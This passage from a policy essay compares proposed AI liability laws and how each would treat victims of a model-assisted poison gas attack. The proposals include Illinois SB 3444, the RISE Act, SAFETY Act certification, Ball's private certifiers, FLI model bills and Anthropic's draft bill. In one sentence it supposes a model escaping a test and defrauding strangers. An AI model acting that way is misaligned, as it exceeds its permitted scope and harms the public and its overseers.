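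SB 3444 could also discourage testing. A developer keeps its immunity if it runs only the few tests it promised and learns nothing from them, but any further test could produce evidence that later helps to prove recklessness.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift from resisting restrictive legislation to promoting a law that critics consider unusually permissive. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic backed an opposing bill. Supporters of the OpenAI-backed bill can argue that the public would learn more about how developers test their models, and that a company could meet Illinois's requirements through commitments it had already made elsewhere. But California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks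 without giving them immunity in return.

The Illinois Senate extended the bill's deadlines three times, then sent it back on May 22 to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It was still there in mid-June and will lapse if it does not pass before the current legislature's term ends in January 2027.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would also reward disclosure, but its immunity would apply to everyday errors. It would cover mistakes that an AI product makes when a doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, tell professionals about its known limitations, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a new way the model fails. The bill would override state claims covered by the immunity,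 although the text on congress.wiki preserves claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The reasoning resembles a rule in drug cases, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A professional who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answers, and a patient can still sue a doctor who doesn't. But some errors are hard for even a careful doctor to spot. If the doctor acted reasonably and the developer is immune, the patient can't recover damages from either.

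The RISE Act also does more to encourage disclosure than repair. A developer that learns its model sometimes miscalculates children's doses loses its immunity if it hides the problem. If it describes the problem in its documentation and keeps selling the model, it probably keeps the immunity, unless a court finds the decision reckless. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

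### Protection for passing a review

The SAFETY Act of 2002 made liability protection depend on a government review. Congress passed it because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed in a terrorist attack. The maker of an explosives detector, for example, can submit it to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines the evidence that it works.

The Act has two levels of protection. The first, designation, sends claims arising from a terrorist attack to federal court, rules out punitive damages and caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires. The second, certification, follows a fuller review of the product's design and safety and creates a presumption that the seller is not liable. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the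 department.

This precedent improves on SB 3444 in two ways. An official reviews the evidence before the protection begins, and designation leaves victims with an insurance policy to claim against. But it fits AI less well. The department considers whether a product would stay off the market without protection, but the leading AI developers have sold their models widely without any. Designations also last five to eight years, but an AI model can change enough within weeks to make an audit misleading.

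Courts have barely tested the Act. In 2017, a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, asked federal courts to rule that the Act protected it because the concert's security contractor had a certification. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million before any judge ruled on its argument.

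Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar exchange for AI. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

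Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. But if the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier covered would lose protection. That risk would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and the commission might hesitate to use it because it would punish careful companies for another company's failure.

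Ball mainly argues that AI will be as basic to the economy as electricity or the telephone. People defrauded by telephone cannot sue the phone company. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and Ball thinks almost any harm is foreseeable from a technology that can do most intellectual work. He also objects that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. By his figures, about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

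The comparison with the telephone is only partly convincing. A phone company does not answer the fraudster's questions, whereas an AI developer trains its model on how to respond and can often monitor its use. Ball notes that governments heavily regulate many of the industries that have this protection, while his scheme would be voluntary. The vaccine programme also pays injured people from a fund, which his outline lacks.

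Whether victims as a group would gain depends on how much safer certification made the models. Suppose misuse of a model causes $100 million of harm a year, and victims recover $40 million of it in court and bear the other $60 million themselves. If certification ended their claims, they would be better off only if it reduced the harm to less than $60 million. If it reduced the harm only to $90 million, they would be $30 million worse off even though the model was safer.

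Under Ball's proposal, much would depend on what counts as "misuse". The man with the poison gas plainly misused the model, but it is harder to say whether the deluded man who attacked his brother misused a chatbot that agreed with him. OpenAI has already argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and under the proposal that argument could decide whether a family had a claim.

Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. In 2025 he wrote that few people would object to holding OpenAI liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Under his proposal, OpenAI could still be sued for the Hugging Face intrusion but would be protected from the commuters' claims. An immunity for safety work would do the reverse. Ball's version is easier to defend on this point, because a company has much more control over its own tests than over its customers.

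He also suggests weaker versions. One would give full protection only for smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, the opposite of the threshold in SB 3444. Another would replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness, so this would disadvantage them much less than immunity would, but it might persuade fewer developers to join. A separate draft statute by Ball favours one national framework for developers but would preserve states' general common law.

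California's SB 813 was an attempt to put this kind of exchange into law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with support from Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. The state's Attorney General would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. In an early version, certification was a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. This defence was broader than Ball's proposal because it did not depend on misuse. The brother could have lost his claim even if the user had followed the developer's rules. Any bill that had not become law when the legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, lapsed.

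### Liability that depends on testing

Other proposals leave victims' claims in place and make poor testing more expensive. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would classify the most capable AI models as products and require courts to consider how well the developer had tested a model when deciding whether it was defective.

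The tests would have to be reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Courts would consider whether the red team had enough expertise, time and access, and whether the developer had tested its controls under realistic conditions and retested after changing the model. Good testing would help a developer in court but would not guarantee a win. Complying with a regulation or an industry standard would not be a complete defence either.

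The bill is also meant to stop companies from benefiting from poor records. A developer would have to keep its test results for six years, along with records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If it could not produce these records, the court could assume that the missing ones would have hurt its case. A company that had never tested would have no results to produce, so the rule could work much like the presumption that penalized ignorance in the earlier worked example.

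Critics can fairly object that testing is a strange measure of a defect. Products liability is supposed to judge the product, and a flaw is equally dangerous whether the developer looked for it for a day or a year. The bill in effect adds a question about negligence. It also lists many factors without ranking them, so a developer could not be sure how much testing would be enough. Pierce made the same complaint about chemicals. Still, uncertainty about how a court will judge its tests gives a developer some reason to do more of them, which guaranteed immunity would not.

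A companion proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would add strict liability for catastrophic harm and leave negligence claims in place. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model. This is almost the reverse of SB 3444, because careful testing would be no defence to the new claim. Both proposals are model laws, with no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

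Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures might consider. A developer that lost a lawsuit to a victim would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically. After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a company that had hired no such experts could be personally liable. That would give them a reason to be careful even if the company was close to bankruptcy.

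The extra damages might have to be large. In the earlier example, a court would have to multiply damages against a company that hadn't tested its model by more than 2.6 before testing became the company's cheapest choice. The penalty would also apply only after a victim had won, so if nobody could trace an attack to a model, its developer would pay nothing for having failed to investigate.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that a developer could face penalties if it caused a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer had adopted, and that precaution might well have prevented the catastrophe. Its directors could be personally liable too. The most careful company would then set the standard for the rest. But a developer could be penalised for rejecting a precaution that was expensive and usually did little good.

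### Required testing with ordinary liability

A legislature can also require safety work without changing who may sue, as Illinois did in 2026 with SB 315. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that annual outside audits become mandatory on January 1, 2028. Only state officials can enforce the law, but an injured person could argue in an ordinary negligence case that skipping a required audit was careless.

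Anthropic has proposed a similar federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft builds on the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would apply only to companies that make very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that these companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators.

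The draft does not appear to protect developers from claims for damages. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, but Cimino said this threshold would not absolve companies of liability. The commuters could therefore sue as they can now.

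Baker Botts' summary mentions no rule about the use of test results or evaluators' reports in court. Without one, the commuters' lawyers could demand these documents in discovery, and the developer could withhold them only under existing privileges. Anyone could read a published report without discovery.

The draft would have a greater effect on court orders. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only the federal Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If the draft became law, states might still win damages for past harm but be unable to stop work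 that threatened further harm.

Anthropic says the limits on blocking a model protect against abuse of government power. Critics reply that the limits would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ramakrishnan calling the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July.

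Bullock also objects that the government would not license the evaluators, so they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Ball tries to prevent this by making certifiers' licences revocable. But a lenient audit would do less harm under Anthropic's draft than under Ball's scheme, because the draft would let victims keep their claims.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic will rewrite the provisions that would override state law. In November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

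### The missed flaw and the ignored flaw

The table applies each liability rule to the poison gas attack. It assumes that the developer met any formal conditions for protection, and that the SAFETY Act's rules extended to AI models and to this attack.

| Rule | Careful tests missed the flaw | The company found the flaw and ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Victims probably lose | Victims probably win, perhaps with punitive damages |
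| Illinois SB 3444 | No claim | A claim only if they prove recklessness |
| Ball's certification | No claim | A claim only if they prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| California SB 813, early version | No claim against a certified developer | Possibly no claim, since the defence depended on the certificate |
| RISE Act | Does not apply, because the user was not a professional | Does not apply |
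| SAFETY Act rules | Capped damages after designation, probably no claim after certification | The same, unless the company misled the government to get certified |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Good tests help the company, but victims could still win | Victims have strong evidence of a defect |
| Ramakrishnan's extra damages | As under negligence | As under negligence, with extra damages if the company hired no independent experts or hid the harm |

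The first column shows why developers want immunity. A jury that has heard from 150 injured people may decide that more testing would have found the flaw, even if no reasonable company would have done more. Immunity removes that risk, and the victims lose little if their claims were weak.

The second column depends on what the victims can prove. Ignoring a clear warning about poison gas looks reckless. But managers might say they had added a filter and honestly thought it would work, and that conduct could be careless without being reckless. The commuters would then win under ordinary negligence but lose under SB 3444. They might still win under Ball's proposal if the mistake was serious enough to be gross negligence.

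The commuters would need the red team's report and the managers' emails to prove recklessness. A judge might dismiss their case before discovery if they could not already point to facts suggesting that the company knew of the risk. SB 3444 requires a published summary of test results, but the developer writes it and may redact it. If the legislature also created a privilege for test records, the exception for recklessness would rarely help anyone.

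Ramakrishnan's extra damages would penalise a company that failed to investigate, but not one that hired good evaluators, read their warning, released the model anyway and promptly reported the attack. Courts would need ordinary punitive damages to punish that company, so a legislature that adopted his penalties should keep them.

A conditional liability shield could distinguish a company that missed a flaw from one that ignored its red team if the conditions covered what a company did with its findings. For example, a statute could protect a developer only if an independent reviewer had seen all the test results and the developer had either fixed each serious flaw or given the reviewer a written reason for leaving it. The company that missed the flaw would qualify, while the one that ignored its red team would have to persuade the reviewer, delay the release, or hide the result and lose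 its protection.
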